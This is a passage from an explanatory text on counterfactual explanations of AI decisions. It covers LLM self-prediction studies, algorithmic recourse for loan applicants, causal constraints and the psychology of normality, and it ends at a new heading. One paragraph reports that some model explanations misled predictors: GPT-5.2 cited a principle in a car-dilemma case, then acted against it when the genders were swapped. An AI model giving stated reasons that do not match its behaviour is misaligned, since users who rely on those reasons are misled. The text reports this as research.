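More recent models still mispredict their own behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a maths problem whose answer is 623. Both models predicted that inserting a short misleading statement would not change their answer, but with the statement inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Across a wider set of tests, models had some limited ability to predict their own behaviour. In one of these tests, the model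 has to find an edit that would change its answer. The score depends only on whether the edit works, so it doesn't show whether newer models have become better at finding the smallest change.

Explanations can still be useful when they are imperfect. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked other models to predict each model's answer to a slightly changed question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by between 11% and 37% of the maximum possible increase. For example, an increase from 70% to 76% would be 6 of a possible 30 points, or 20%.

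Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A user who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

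People also seem to benefit from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped participants predict a model's answers to changed questions and made them more confident. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers changed the questions.

Researchers disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, which suggests some self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of it in another test. They trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, and the models improved even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. But a different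 model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well. Both results could be right, because the studies differ in whether the models had special training and in what the models had to produce.

Training can also keep a model's statements up to date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to state whether removing a cue, such as a hint in the question, would change their answer. The training labels described an earlier version of the model, but where the trained model's behaviour had since changed, its statements matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. This only worked if the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the earlier version's. Training on longer explanations is less promising so far, as Karvonen and colleagues found that it produced confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

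### What a chatbot's "if" is worth

When a chatbot says it would have answered differently if something had changed, it is making a prediction. The prediction may be correct, but the chatbot has usually not tested it. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation does not test it either.

A user who wants to rely on the statement should enter both versions of the question in new conversations, several times each, because answers can vary by chance. Karvonen and colleagues did this 30 times per version when the model Gemma 3 misread a piece of code. Gemma made the mistake 26 times when the parameters were named "max" and "min", and once when they were named "a" and "b". This is strong evidence that the names caused the mistake, and it doesn't depend on any explanation from Gemma.

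If the answer changes, the user knows that this edit is enough to change it, but not whether it is the smallest or the only edit that would. When the edit changes a single number, she can often find the boundary herself. If the heart-disease prediction is high risk at 135 and low risk at 110, she can try 122 next and keep halving the gap. Five such checks narrow it to one unit, if the prediction switches only once between those two values.

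For someone who cannot run the check, the safest explanation to believe is one that proposes a large change in an obvious direction, though it is also the least informative. An explanation that gives an exact threshold is much less trustworthy. In the 2025 tests, most of the small changes that models proposed would not have changed their predictions, so a patient told that a blood pressure of 130 would have put him at low risk should not treat 130 as a target.

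## Keeping contrasts that a person can act on

An applicant who wants recourse needs a contrast case she can act on. Even a valid, close and realistic case may not help her. For example, if a bank tells a 28-year-old woman that it would have approved her at 45, all she can do is wait.

### What can change, and how

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, separated the features a person can change from those she can't. They noted that some features change in only one direction, such as having a doctorate, which people can gain but not lose. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, added a category for features that a person can't change directly but that change when something else does. For example, an applicant can't set her own credit score, but it may rise if her salary or savings do.

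| Kind of feature | Example | Rule for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change it | Race | Keep it fixed, along with anything that affects it |
| It changes in one direction | Age, having a doctorate | Allow changes in that direction only |
| It changes only as a result of other features | Credit score | Never change it directly, but recalculate it when its causes change |
| The person controls it | Savings | Allow changes, at a cost |

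These categories describe what can change in the world, which may differ from what people find easy to imagine being different. Whether a feature can change sometimes also depends on other features. In one of Karimi and colleagues' examples, a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has brought her blood pressure under control. *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses a similar classification to decide how to word the advice.

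### Searching only for possible changes

Ustun and colleagues' method works for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the loan model does. For each feature that a person can change, someone lists the permitted changes. The method then uses integer programming, a technique for choosing the best combination of options from such lists, to find the easiest set of changes that flips the decision.

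Suppose our applicant, who is $25,000 short of the threshold, could get a pay rise of $5,000 or $10,000 and save up to $4,000 more, in steps of $1,000. Two combinations bring her exactly to the threshold. If $20,000 of salary or $5,000 of savings again counts as one unit, a $5,000 rise with $4,000 of savings comes to 1.05 units, and a $10,000 rise with $3,000 of savings comes to 1.10. The method would recommend the first because it is the smaller change. If she could save only $2,000 more, even the larger rise would leave her $5,000 short, and the method would prove that she has no recourse within these limits. But when a gradient search fails, a solution may still exist. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the integer programme gave an answer in less than a tenth of a second.

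They measure the cost of a change by how far it moves the person in the ranking of the whole population. One of their formulas assigns higher costs near the top, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs between six and seven times as much as moving from the 50th to the 55th. Like the MAD scaling, this reflects differences between people rather than how hard a change is for one person, but an expert can adjust the costs.

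The same calculation can reveal problems with a model before anyone uses it. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. The models that used fewer features were about as accurate as the others, but they left some people with no way to get approved because one feature recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted on a loan, which a customer can't change. Recording only recent defaults would let refused customers qualify eventually.

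Recourse can also be harder for one group than another. On a German credit dataset, its difficulty differed between men and women with similar predicted risk, although the model did not use gender. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) warn that the smallest change for members of one group may be to their age or educational background. They propose adding fairness rules to the search so that similar people get comparable options, as do different groups.

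A search restricted to possible changes can still produce bad advice. One list of changes that Ustun and colleagues generated for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none.

### A nearby input is not yet an action

Features can also affect one another. *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) gives the example of a medical system that advises someone to gain weight and lower her body mass index. Each change is possible alone, but gaining weight raises an adult's index.

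Karimi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual explanation describes where a person needs to get to but not how to get there. They propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the closest input, and calculating everything that would follow from each action. The loan model used throughout this account comes from their paper, where they add the assumption that people save 30% of their salary:

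savings = 0.3 × salary + a personal amount

The calculation has three steps.

1. It works out the applicant's personal amount from her actual figures. This is $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. It changes the feature she would act on, here by raising her salary to $85,000.
3. It recalculates the features that depend on it. Her savings become 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her score is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so she gets the loan. The table compares this action with the two simple counterfactuals. The cost covers only the change she has to make herself.

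| Advice | Salary afterwards | Savings afterwards | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save $5,000 more | $75,000 | $30,000 | 1.00 |
| Earn $25,000 more and save none of it | $100,000 | $25,000 | 1.25 |
| Earn $10,000 more and save as usual | $85,000 | $28,000 | 0.50 |

A method that looks for the closest input would reject the last row, because both features change and the total distance is 1.10. Yet of the three options, it takes the least effort to carry out. The simple counterfactual overstated the raise she needs by $15,000 because it held her savings constant.

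In other cases, ignoring these effects makes the advice fail. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude. But if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the model may predict no better yield at the new site. Karimi and colleagues proved that making the changes listed in a counterfactual reliably produces the case it describes only if the changed features do not affect any others. Otherwise the person would also have to keep the affected features from changing, which may be expensive or impossible.

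It also matters whether an action adds to existing influences or replaces them. If the applicant's family gives her $2,500, the gift adds to whatever she saves from her salary. With a pay rise of $5,000, she would have $29,000 in savings and reach the threshold. Farmers who build a heated greenhouse, by contrast, replace the effect of altitude on temperature. Someone has to decide which kind of action is realistic before the search begins.

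Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on the German credit data. A model classed a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. Under the simple counterfactual, he would have to wait until he was 38. Under the causal method, he could reapply after one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. For 50 refused applicants, the simple counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another.

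Those percentages depend on causal equations that Karimi and colleagues fitted to the data themselves. They had also proved that, if the causal model is right, following their method's advice never takes more effort than following the simple method's. The experiment therefore shows how much effort their method might save, but it doesn't test whether the advice would work for real borrowers.

### What if nobody knows the causes?

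Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known. In the loan example, the right advice depends on how much of a pay rise the applicant would save.

| Share of the rise she saves | Score gained per dollar of salary | Rise she needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $25,000 |
| 10% | $1.50 | About $16,700 |
| 30% | $2.50 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $3.50 | About $7,100 |

If the bank assumes she saves 30% but she saves only 10%, a rise of $10,000 brings her score to $215,000 and the bank refuses her again. The equation also leaves out the time she would need to save the extra $3,000, which is about a year on the new salary. The simple counterfactual sets the target too high if she saves anything, but it is safer when nobody knows her habits.

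More data will not fully solve this. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that when an action affects other features, no amount or type of data can generally guarantee recourse unless the true equations are known. In a simplified version of their argument, half of all customers have high savings and half have low, whatever their salary. A higher salary might leave everyone's habits unchanged, or it might turn every saver into a spender and every spender into a saver. Both possibilities would produce the same statistics, even in an experiment that assigned salaries at random, because each customer would be observed at only one salary. But any particular applicant who got a raise would end up with high savings in one case and low savings in the other.

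The paper offers two ways to give advice that will probably work. One considers many possible equations for how features affect each other and recommends an action only if the expected result clears the threshold by a margin, which is larger when the equations' predictions vary more. The other estimates how the action affects people similar to the applicant, without assuming any form for the equations. Both still require knowing which features affect which. In tests on simulated and partly simulated loan data, relying on a single best guess at the equations often produced advice that failed or required more effort than necessary.

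People may also draw causal conclusions that the model cannot support. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 people and found that counterfactual explanations of a system's predictions unjustifiably changed what people believed about causes in the real world. A bank's model might favour applicants with a landline telephone, but that doesn't mean installing one makes anybody better at repaying a loan.

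### What the advice leaves out

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual advice rests on easily overlooked assumptions, including that each feature corresponds to a separate action. In their counterexample, a borrower can increase her income by changing jobs or waiting for a raise, and both also affect how long she has been in her job.

Suppose another lender adds $5,000 to an applicant's salary for each year in her current job and approves totals of at least $100,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has been in her job for four years has a total of $95,000, so the lender tells her that she needed to earn $5,000 more. If she moves to a job that pays $85,000, her years in the job reset to zero and her total falls to $85,000, so the lender would reject her again even though she earns $10,000 more. If she stays in her current job for another six months and gets a $2,500 raise, her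 total reaches $77,500 + 4.5 × $5,000 = $100,000 and the lender would approve her.

The lender could have prevented the mistake by telling her not to change jobs. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that the features a person must not change can matter as much as the explanation itself. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing these features or adding a buffer to the target. In our original loan model, a savings target of $31,000 instead of $30,000 would protect the applicant against a $5,000 fall in salary.

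A second mistaken assumption is that more of a recommended change always helps. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed five or more, so someone advised to stay longer could stay too long. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes a similar point about an applicant whom a lender tells to raise her account balance to $14,000. With a complex model, that target may stop being valid if her other features change in the meantime, though she will assume it still holds.

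Advice about a loan can also conflict with the rest of a person's life, which the bank knows little about. Someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job is unlikely to stay in the old one to improve a credit application. A change that takes more effort than another may still be worth making if it has benefits beyond the loan, as a higher salary does.

### Advice that expires

Lenders regularly retrain their models, and an applicant may need a year or more to follow the advice. Suppose the bank raises its threshold from $225,000 to $235,000 while she is saving. When she returns with the $30,000 it asked for, she scores $225,000, and the bank refuses her because she now needs $32,000.

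One remedy is for the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that the bank must approve anyone who makes the recommended changes. Barocas and colleagues attribute this proposal to Wachter and colleagues. It would protect the applicant, but the bank would sometimes have to lend to people it now considers too risky.

Another approach is to recommend a change that goes further past the decision boundary. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, introduced ROAR, a method that searches for changes that remain valid when the model shifts. For example, if the bank expected its threshold to rise by at most $10,000, it could recommend saving $32,000 from the start. The applicant may then save more than she needs, although the paper proves a limit on this extra cost.

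The advice can itself add to the need for retraining. An applicant could borrow $5,000 from a relative to increase her bank balance, which would get her approved without making her more likely to repay. If many applicants did this, balances would become a worse guide to repayment, and a retrained model would probably give them less weight. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) argues that advice should improve the real outcome as well as the prediction, partly because advice that changes only the prediction is less likely to work after the model is retrained. For a lender, that means recommending changes that make people better able to repay.

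### Letting people set the limits

*Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions* (Langer and Valera, 2024) proposes that people affected by AI decisions, as distinct from the people who use the systems, have a primary need for explanations they can act on. But to judge what a particular person can act on, a bank would need to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the bank would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy.

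*FOCUS* (2019), a paper on counterfactuals for models that combine many decision trees, argues that the affected person, not the developer, should decide what is actionable. She could tell the system that she can save more but cannot change jobs, and the system would search within those limits. But she may not think of every limit in advance, so she would probably need to reject some suggestions and have the system search again.

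Two experiments have tested systems that let users shape the search. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) adapted the alien-feeding game described earlier. They recruited 101 people and analysed data from the 70 who finished, 24 of whom received no explanations. The others received counterfactuals that used their input, either from DiCE or from UFCE, a method designed around user feedback. UFCE improved performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust, and people relied on its suggestions more than on DiCE's. No group received the same explanations without being able to give input, so the benefit may have come from UFCE's suggestions and not from the control it gave people.

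In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave 64 non-experts equivalent information about a model but different amounts of control over the counterfactuals they saw. Everyone could generate new sets of counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group could also decide how much each feature counted and which features to exclude. The computer varied these settings at random for a second group and kept them fixed for a third. The groups did not differ in how well they understood the model or how satisfied they were. The people in control reported the most mental effort and frustration, while those with fixed settings felt they understood the model best.

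This is good evidence against giving people controls just to help them understand a model. It is weaker evidence about recourse, because the participants had no decision of their own to change and so no real limits to enter. A loan applicant who knows she can't move house has a reason to use the controls. The bank could spare her most of the effort by starting with sensible defaults and asking only which of a few suggestions she rules out.

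### When to show what nobody can change

A feature that a person cannot change can support a complaint even when it is useless as advice, as with Kenji, the rejected job applicant. *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022) draws the same distinction. Barocas and colleagues add that leaving such features out of an explanation can mislead people into believing that the decision depended on things they could control when it largely depended on their race.

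An applicant who suspects discrimination should therefore get a second search that includes the suspect feature. Changing that feature alone may not reveal a problem. Suppose the loan model applies a hidden $10,000 deduction to the scores of one ethnic group, and our applicant's score of $200,000 includes this deduction. Without it she would score $210,000, and the bank would still refuse her, but she would need only $3,000 more in savings instead of $5,000. The bank could check for this by comparing the smallest change that would get her approved with the smallest change that would get an otherwise identical applicant from another group approved.

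Features a person cannot change also belong in the explanation when they leave that person with no recourse. In a talk at the ICML workshop, Ustun called such a case a "prediction without recourse", meaning that inputs beyond the person's control determine the model's outcome. An applicant whom the bank will always refuse because of an old default should be told so, so that she can apply elsewhere instead of spending a year saving. If the default never happened, knowing the reason also lets her get the bank to correct the record.

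## Changing what is unusual: the alternatives people find normal

Our applicant may be able to raise either her savings or her salary, so knowing what she can act on doesn't always settle which change to show her. Another guide is the change she would imagine anyway. When something goes wrong, people tend to notice what was unusual and imagine the usual thing in its place. A contrast case that replaces something unusual with the usual might seem natural to her and be easier to understand. However, most of the evidence comes from stories about people, not from decisions by AI systems.

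### Undoing the exception

In 1982, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the simulation heuristic, people's habit of judging an event by how easily they can imagine it turning out differently. They gave people a story about Mr Jones, who died on his way home from work when a teenager on drugs drove a truck through a red light and into his car. In one version, Jones left work at his regular time but took a scenic route. In the other, he took his regular route but left early to do some chores. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "If only", as his family might have. As Kahneman and Miller (1986) report in *Norm Theory*, over 80% of the answers that mentioned the route or the time changed whichever had been unusual that day.

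On the day he left early, Jones would also have avoided the accident by taking the scenic route, which the story said he did occasionally. But people seldom undo an accident by adding another unusual event. They prefer what Kahneman and Tversky called "downhill" changes, which remove something unlikely, to "uphill" changes, which add something unlikely, or "horizontal" changes, which swap one event for another that is equally likely.

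Kahneman and Miller developed these findings into norm theory. They argue that people judge how normal an event is after it has happened, by comparing it with what it brings to mind, including memories of similar events and imagined versions of the same one. An event seems abnormal if different outcomes come to mind easily, and normal if it mostly brings to mind events like itself.

Normality in this sense differs from expectation. In one example, two travellers get stuck in the same traffic jam and reach the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, but the other was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Both travellers had expected to miss their flights, yet 96% of 138 people thought the one who missed the delayed flight would be more upset, because it is easier to imagine making up five minutes than half an hour.

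### Do the findings hold up?

Two of Kahneman and Miller's stories compare someone who did something unusual with someone who followed a routine. Kutscher and Feldman (2018) repeated both in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*.

| Story and question | Answer | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drivers each pick up a hitchhiker, who robs them. Who feels more regret? | The driver who almost never picks up hitchhikers | 88% of 138 people | 92% of 342 people |
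| Two men have similar accidents while driving. Who is more upset? | The man on a route he takes only for a change of scenery | 82% of 92 people | 81% of 342 people |

Participants in the replication did not think the unusual route was more dangerous. They rated both accidents about equally random, at roughly 5.7 on a seven-point scale.

Kutscher and Feldman gave all 684 of their participants, 342 in each of two experiments, a third story, about a man shot during a robbery. In the original study, by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland, people recommended more compensation for the man if the robbery happened in a shop he rarely visited. Kutscher and Feldman found no significant difference in compensation in either experiment. Participants did expect the man to feel about half a standard deviation more regret if he had been in the shop he rarely visited.

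That effect is much smaller than in the other two stories. Kutscher and Feldman suggest that the hitchhiker and accident stories exaggerate the effect because they put the exception and the routine side by side. Each participant in the robbery experiments read about only one shopper. A loan applicant usually sees only her own case too, so the robbery result is probably the better guide to how strongly she would react.

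### What else people change

Psychologists have found several other regularities in the changes people imagine. Byrne proposes using such findings to decide which counterfactuals an AI system should show.

| People more readily change | Than | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something a person controlled | Something nobody controlled | Choosing a detour, as opposed to meeting a traffic jam |
| A recent event | An earlier one | Asked to replace one of the letters X and F, most people replace the F |
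| An action | A failure to act | 92% of 138 people thought an investor who lost out by switching shares would feel more regret than one who lost out by keeping them |
| A poor performance, by improving it | A good one, by making it worse | Most people changed the result of a card game by strengthening the losing hand |
| An effect | Its cause | Of those who corrected one figure in a surprising weightlifting record, 86% changed the weight lifted and not the athlete's body weight |

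People also seem reluctant to imagine changes to continuous quantities. Mr Jones would have survived if he had reached the junction a few seconds later, but that change is horizontal, because it swaps one ordinary time for another. This reluctance is a problem for loan explanations, which often change an amount of money. If the applicant's figure is unusual, a bank could make the change feel more natural by describing it as a return to the usual amount.

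These regularities don't always lead to good advice. In the earlier causal example, savings were partly an effect of salary, so people would more readily imagine changing the savings, but a pay rise was the easier way to get the loan.

People also more readily imagine changes to whatever they are focusing on and treat the rest as fixed. Kahneman and Miller suggest this is one reason people blame victims of violence. An account of the crime often takes the attacker's behaviour as given, so readers think about what the victim could have done differently. A loan explanation that describes only the applicant's finances could likewise lead her to question her own choices rather than the bank's threshold.

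### Why people call the unusual event the cause

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that normality also influences which events people call causes. In one of their examples, a student fails a test. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Both statements are true, but only the second is worth thinking about. If she calls her drinking the cause, she has identified something she could sensibly change next time.

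Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish two kinds of norm. A statistical norm describes what usually happens, such as the normal temperature for the time of year. A prescriptive norm describes what ought to happen, and can come from morality, an institution's rules or how a machine should work. They argue that people combine both kinds into one overall judgement of how normal something is.

They tested the effect of prescriptive norms with short stories in which two events together produce an outcome. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that one of the events caused the outcome.

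| Story | Event that broke a norm | Event that followed the norms |
|---|---|---|
| A receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an assistant each take one, though only assistants may do so | Professor: 5.2 | Assistant: 2.8 |
| A patient recovers after a doctor and a pharmacist both approve a drug, though hospital policy forbids its use | Doctor: 3.9 | Pharmacist: 2.5 |
| A machine short-circuits because two wires touch the battery, though only the black one should | Red wire: 4.9 | Black wire: 2.7 |

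In the pen story, professors routinely take pens, so the professor's act stands out because it breaks a rule, not because it is rare. The other two stories address the objection that participants named the professor as the cause because they blamed him. Nobody would blame a doctor for a patient's recovery, or blame a wire at all, but people still gave higher ratings to the event that broke a norm. These two stories came from a study of 3,422 people. The 327 philosophers among them showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that participants had simply confused causation with blame.

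Hitchcock and Knobe also explain why this habit is useful. Suppose a reviewer rejects a paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The writer could have avoided the rejection by getting a different reviewer or by avoiding the word. Getting a different reviewer is the better plan, since avoiding "and" would not help with anyone else. In general, a remedy that removes something unusual is more likely to work again than one that adds a second oddity to cancel the first. They claim only that the habit tends to lead people to good remedies, not that it always leads them to the best one.

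The same reasoning may apply to loans. If an applicant's savings are unusually low for her salary, other lenders may object to this too, so raising them could help her with several applications. But a model can reject applicants for ordinary features, and normality would then be a poor guide to what she should change.

### When the two kinds of norm disagree

Hitchcock and Knobe's single scale of normality may be too simple. In *The Effect of Moral and Statistical Norm Violations in Children's Counterfactual Reasoning*, Genç and Nyhout (2025) adapted the pen story for children. In their version, two pupils each take a pencil, leaving none for the teacher. The children had to say how the teacher could have had one.

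In the first study, with 96 children aged four to nine, one pupil's class was not allowed to take pencils. From a little over six years old, children were more likely than not to imagine this pupil acting differently. The second study, with 95 children aged six to eleven, had no such rule. One pupil always took a pencil, and the other, who had always taken a notebook before, took a pencil that day. Even the oldest children did not reliably change the unusual choice. Genç and Nyhout conclude that morality influences children's thoughts about what could have happened differently at an earlier age than statistical norms do.

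The hitchhiker story shows that adults can also face conflicting norms. In the replication, 95% of people thought the driver who almost never picks up hitchhikers behaved in the more common way, and 91% expected others to criticise the driver who often does. Yet 92% thought the first driver would feel more regret. He had departed from his own habits, while the other had departed from what most people do. An explainer therefore has to decide which standard to use before choosing the "normal" alternative.

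### Imagining possibilities in proportion to their normality

Recent models describe these judgements mathematically. Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe proposed one in 2017, and Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas published another in 2023. In both models, people imagine a sample of possibilities in which normal events occur more often than abnormal ones. The more the outcome depends on an event across that sample, the more they judge the event to be a cause.

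In an example from *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2021), Suzy takes tests in anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly, but passes both and gets in. Suppose physiology is her good subject, so people imagine her passing it in 80% of possibilities and passing anatomy in only 20%. In a simplified version of the models, the importance of each pass is the share of possibilities in which it would change the result.

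| Admission rule | How often anatomy decides the result | How often physiology decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| She must pass both | 80%, whenever she passes physiology | 20%, whenever she passes anatomy |
| One pass is enough | 20%, whenever she fails physiology | 80%, whenever she fails anatomy |

If Suzy needs both passes, her surprising pass in anatomy seems more like the cause. If one is enough, her pass in physiology does, because she would probably have got in with it anyway. Kirfel and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment with 154 people. 89% of participants chose the explanation that named the unusual event when the outcome needed both events, but only 32% did when either would have been enough.

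This reversal matters less for counterfactual explanations that change one feature, because such a change is valid only if the decision depended on the feature's original value. Our applicant was refused only because her savings and salary were both low, so raising either one far enough would have got her the loan. Her case therefore resembles the school that requires both passes, and people should prefer to hear about the more unusual feature. Suppose another bank refuses anyone who has a recent default or a very low income. An applicant with both problems resembles the case in which one pass is enough, but changing either feature alone would not get her approved. A valid counterfactual has to change both, so the bank does not have to choose between them.

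### An event that never had an effect

O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025) tested a more surprising prediction in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*. In their first experiment, Mike knocks a bottle in a bar, Jack reaches to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack out of the way. The bottle falls and spills. People usually regard Mike as more of a cause than Peter, although the spill depended on both of them.

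According to the sampling models, this preference should depend on how likely Jack was to catch the bottle. Peter's push makes a difference only in possibilities where Jack would otherwise have caught it, so people should see Peter as more of a cause if a catch was likely. O'Neill and colleagues told some participants that Jack was a skilled juggler within easy reach of the bottle, and others that he was slow and could hardly reach it. Participants rated how much they agreed that Mike or Peter caused the spill, from 0 to 1.

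| Jack's chance of catching the bottle | Mike | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Poor | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The gap between Mike and Peter was much smaller when Jack had a good chance. A second experiment used five new stories and about 2,000 people. In one story, James is tired after a morning of paperwork because a barista secretly gave him decaffeinated coffee. Participants saw the barista as more of a cause if James drank coffee every day than if he almost never did. The evidence for this kind of effect was strong in three stories, moderate in the fourth and weak in the fifth.

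These results are hard to explain unless people imagine alternatives. Jack never touched the bottle and James never drank real coffee, so neither event affected the outcome. This suggests that when an AI decision is explained with a contrast case, people's reaction may depend on features that the case leaves unchanged. For example, a change in savings may seem important to a loan applicant only if she finds it normal for someone with her salary to get a loan.

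### What people infer from an explanation

If people usually name unusual causes, a listener can infer that a named cause was unusual. Suppose Suzy says that she got into medical school because she passed anatomy, and the listener knows that she had to pass anatomy and one other subject. It then seems likely that anatomy was her weak subject. Kirfel and colleagues tested whether people draw such conclusions.

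Some participants watched animations of two billiard balls, one with an 80% chance of getting past a barrier and the other with a 20% chance. Others saw two employees enter an office and set off an alarm, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. Participants later saw a similar scene without the information about what was normal. They were told which of the two events a fictional observer had named as the cause, and judged whether that event was the normal or the abnormal one. On a scale where 100 meant certainly abnormal, their average answer was 85 when the outcome had needed both events. When either event would have been enough, it was 41, slightly towards normal.

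A second experiment, with 143 people, reversed the problem. Participants knew whether Ben had named a normal or an abnormal event, and had to work out whether the outcome had needed both events. The answer should depend on how often people name abnormal causes in each situation. In this experiment, participants' own explanations named the abnormal event 87% of the time when the outcome needed both and 33% of the time when either was enough. If the two situations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an abnormal cause came from the first situation:

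0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

Participants' average answer was 74 out of 100, very close to this prediction.

An applicant could wrongly draw the same kind of conclusion from a loan explanation. Suppose her $25,000 in savings is typical of the bank's customers, but her $75,000 salary is $20,000 below the typical figure. If the savings MAD is $5,000 and the salary MAD is $20,000, the closest counterfactual still changes her savings. If the bank tells her she would have got the loan with $30,000 in savings, she might think her savings are unusually low, when in fact her salary is. Kirfel and colleagues studied "because" statements from a person, and people may not interpret an algorithm's counterfactuals in exactly the same way. Still, the bank could prevent the mistake by adding that her savings are typical.

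### Choosing a contrast case by normality

These findings suggest choosing, among the valid changes, the one that leaves the person least unusual. For numerical features, the explainer can reuse the MAD-scaled distance but measure it from the typical values instead of the person's own.

Suppose customers on the applicant's salary typically have $30,000 in savings, and the savings MAD is $2,000. Her savings are then 2.5 MADs below normal. Her salary is typical, and the salary MAD is $20,000. The table shows the distance for each of the four changes compared earlier and how unusual the change would leave her. For simplicity, it keeps typical savings at $30,000 in every row.

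| Change | Distance from her application | How unusual she would be |
|---|---|---|
| Savings of $30,000 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| Salary of $100,000 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Salary of $50,000 and savings of $35,000 | 6.25 | 3.75 |

Choosing by scaled distance gives the alternative with the higher salary, while choosing by normality gives the one with higher savings. Both results follow from the small median absolute deviation (MAD) of savings. Most customers have similar savings, so the applicant's $5,000 shortfall is unusual, and making it up counts as a large change in the distance formula. The more unusual her savings are by this measure, the more heavily the formula penalizes the change that would make them normal.

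The higher salary would also look odd. She would earn more than most customers but still have less in savings, and people who earn $100,000 probably save more than $30,000. People seldom imagine this kind of change because it keeps the original exception and adds another.

However, the normality rule doesn't always produce a short explanation. If typical savings were $28,000, raising hers to that level would not get her the loan. The rule would then select the third row, in which her savings are normal and her salary is slightly above normal, even though this changes two features instead of one.

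The normality rule resembles the plausibility constraints described earlier, but those constraints only exclude unrealistic cases and still favour the closest remaining one. A salary of $100,000 with savings of $25,000 might well be common enough to satisfy them. Under the normality rule, the system instead looks for the feature that makes this applicant unusual and tries to change it to a more normal value.

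It also covers only statistical norms. Late payments might be common among a bank's customers, but they still break the terms of a loan. Hitchcock and Knobe's results suggest that people would find a late payment more natural to change than an equally common feature that breaks no rule. Which features involve a broken rule can't be worked out from frequencies alone, so someone would have to add that information to the algorithm.

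### Normal for whom?

The rule depends heavily on the comparison group. Kahneman and Miller discuss an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife says the parsnips caused it, and his doctor says the ulcer did. They don't really disagree, because his wife compares today with other days, when he had the ulcer but felt fine, while the doctor compares him with other people.

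A bank is in the doctor's position because it compares the applicant with other customers. The applicant is more likely to compare her finances now with her finances last year. If she has always had about $25,000 in savings but has just moved to a lower-paid job, she will see her salary as what changed. In the bank's data, however, her savings may be unusual and her salary typical.

Naming the comparison can remove the confusion. In a study that Kahneman and Miller describe, student nurses and graduate nurses were asked why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned the profession, while the graduates more often mentioned their own personalities. The difference disappeared when the question specified a comparison, either with some other profession or with their friends, most of whom had chosen differently. Similarly, a bank could tell the applicant that people on her salary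 usually have about $30,000 in savings, and that she would have got the loan with that amount. She would then know what the bank means by normal, and could object if the comparison seemed unfair.

### Evidence from AI decisions

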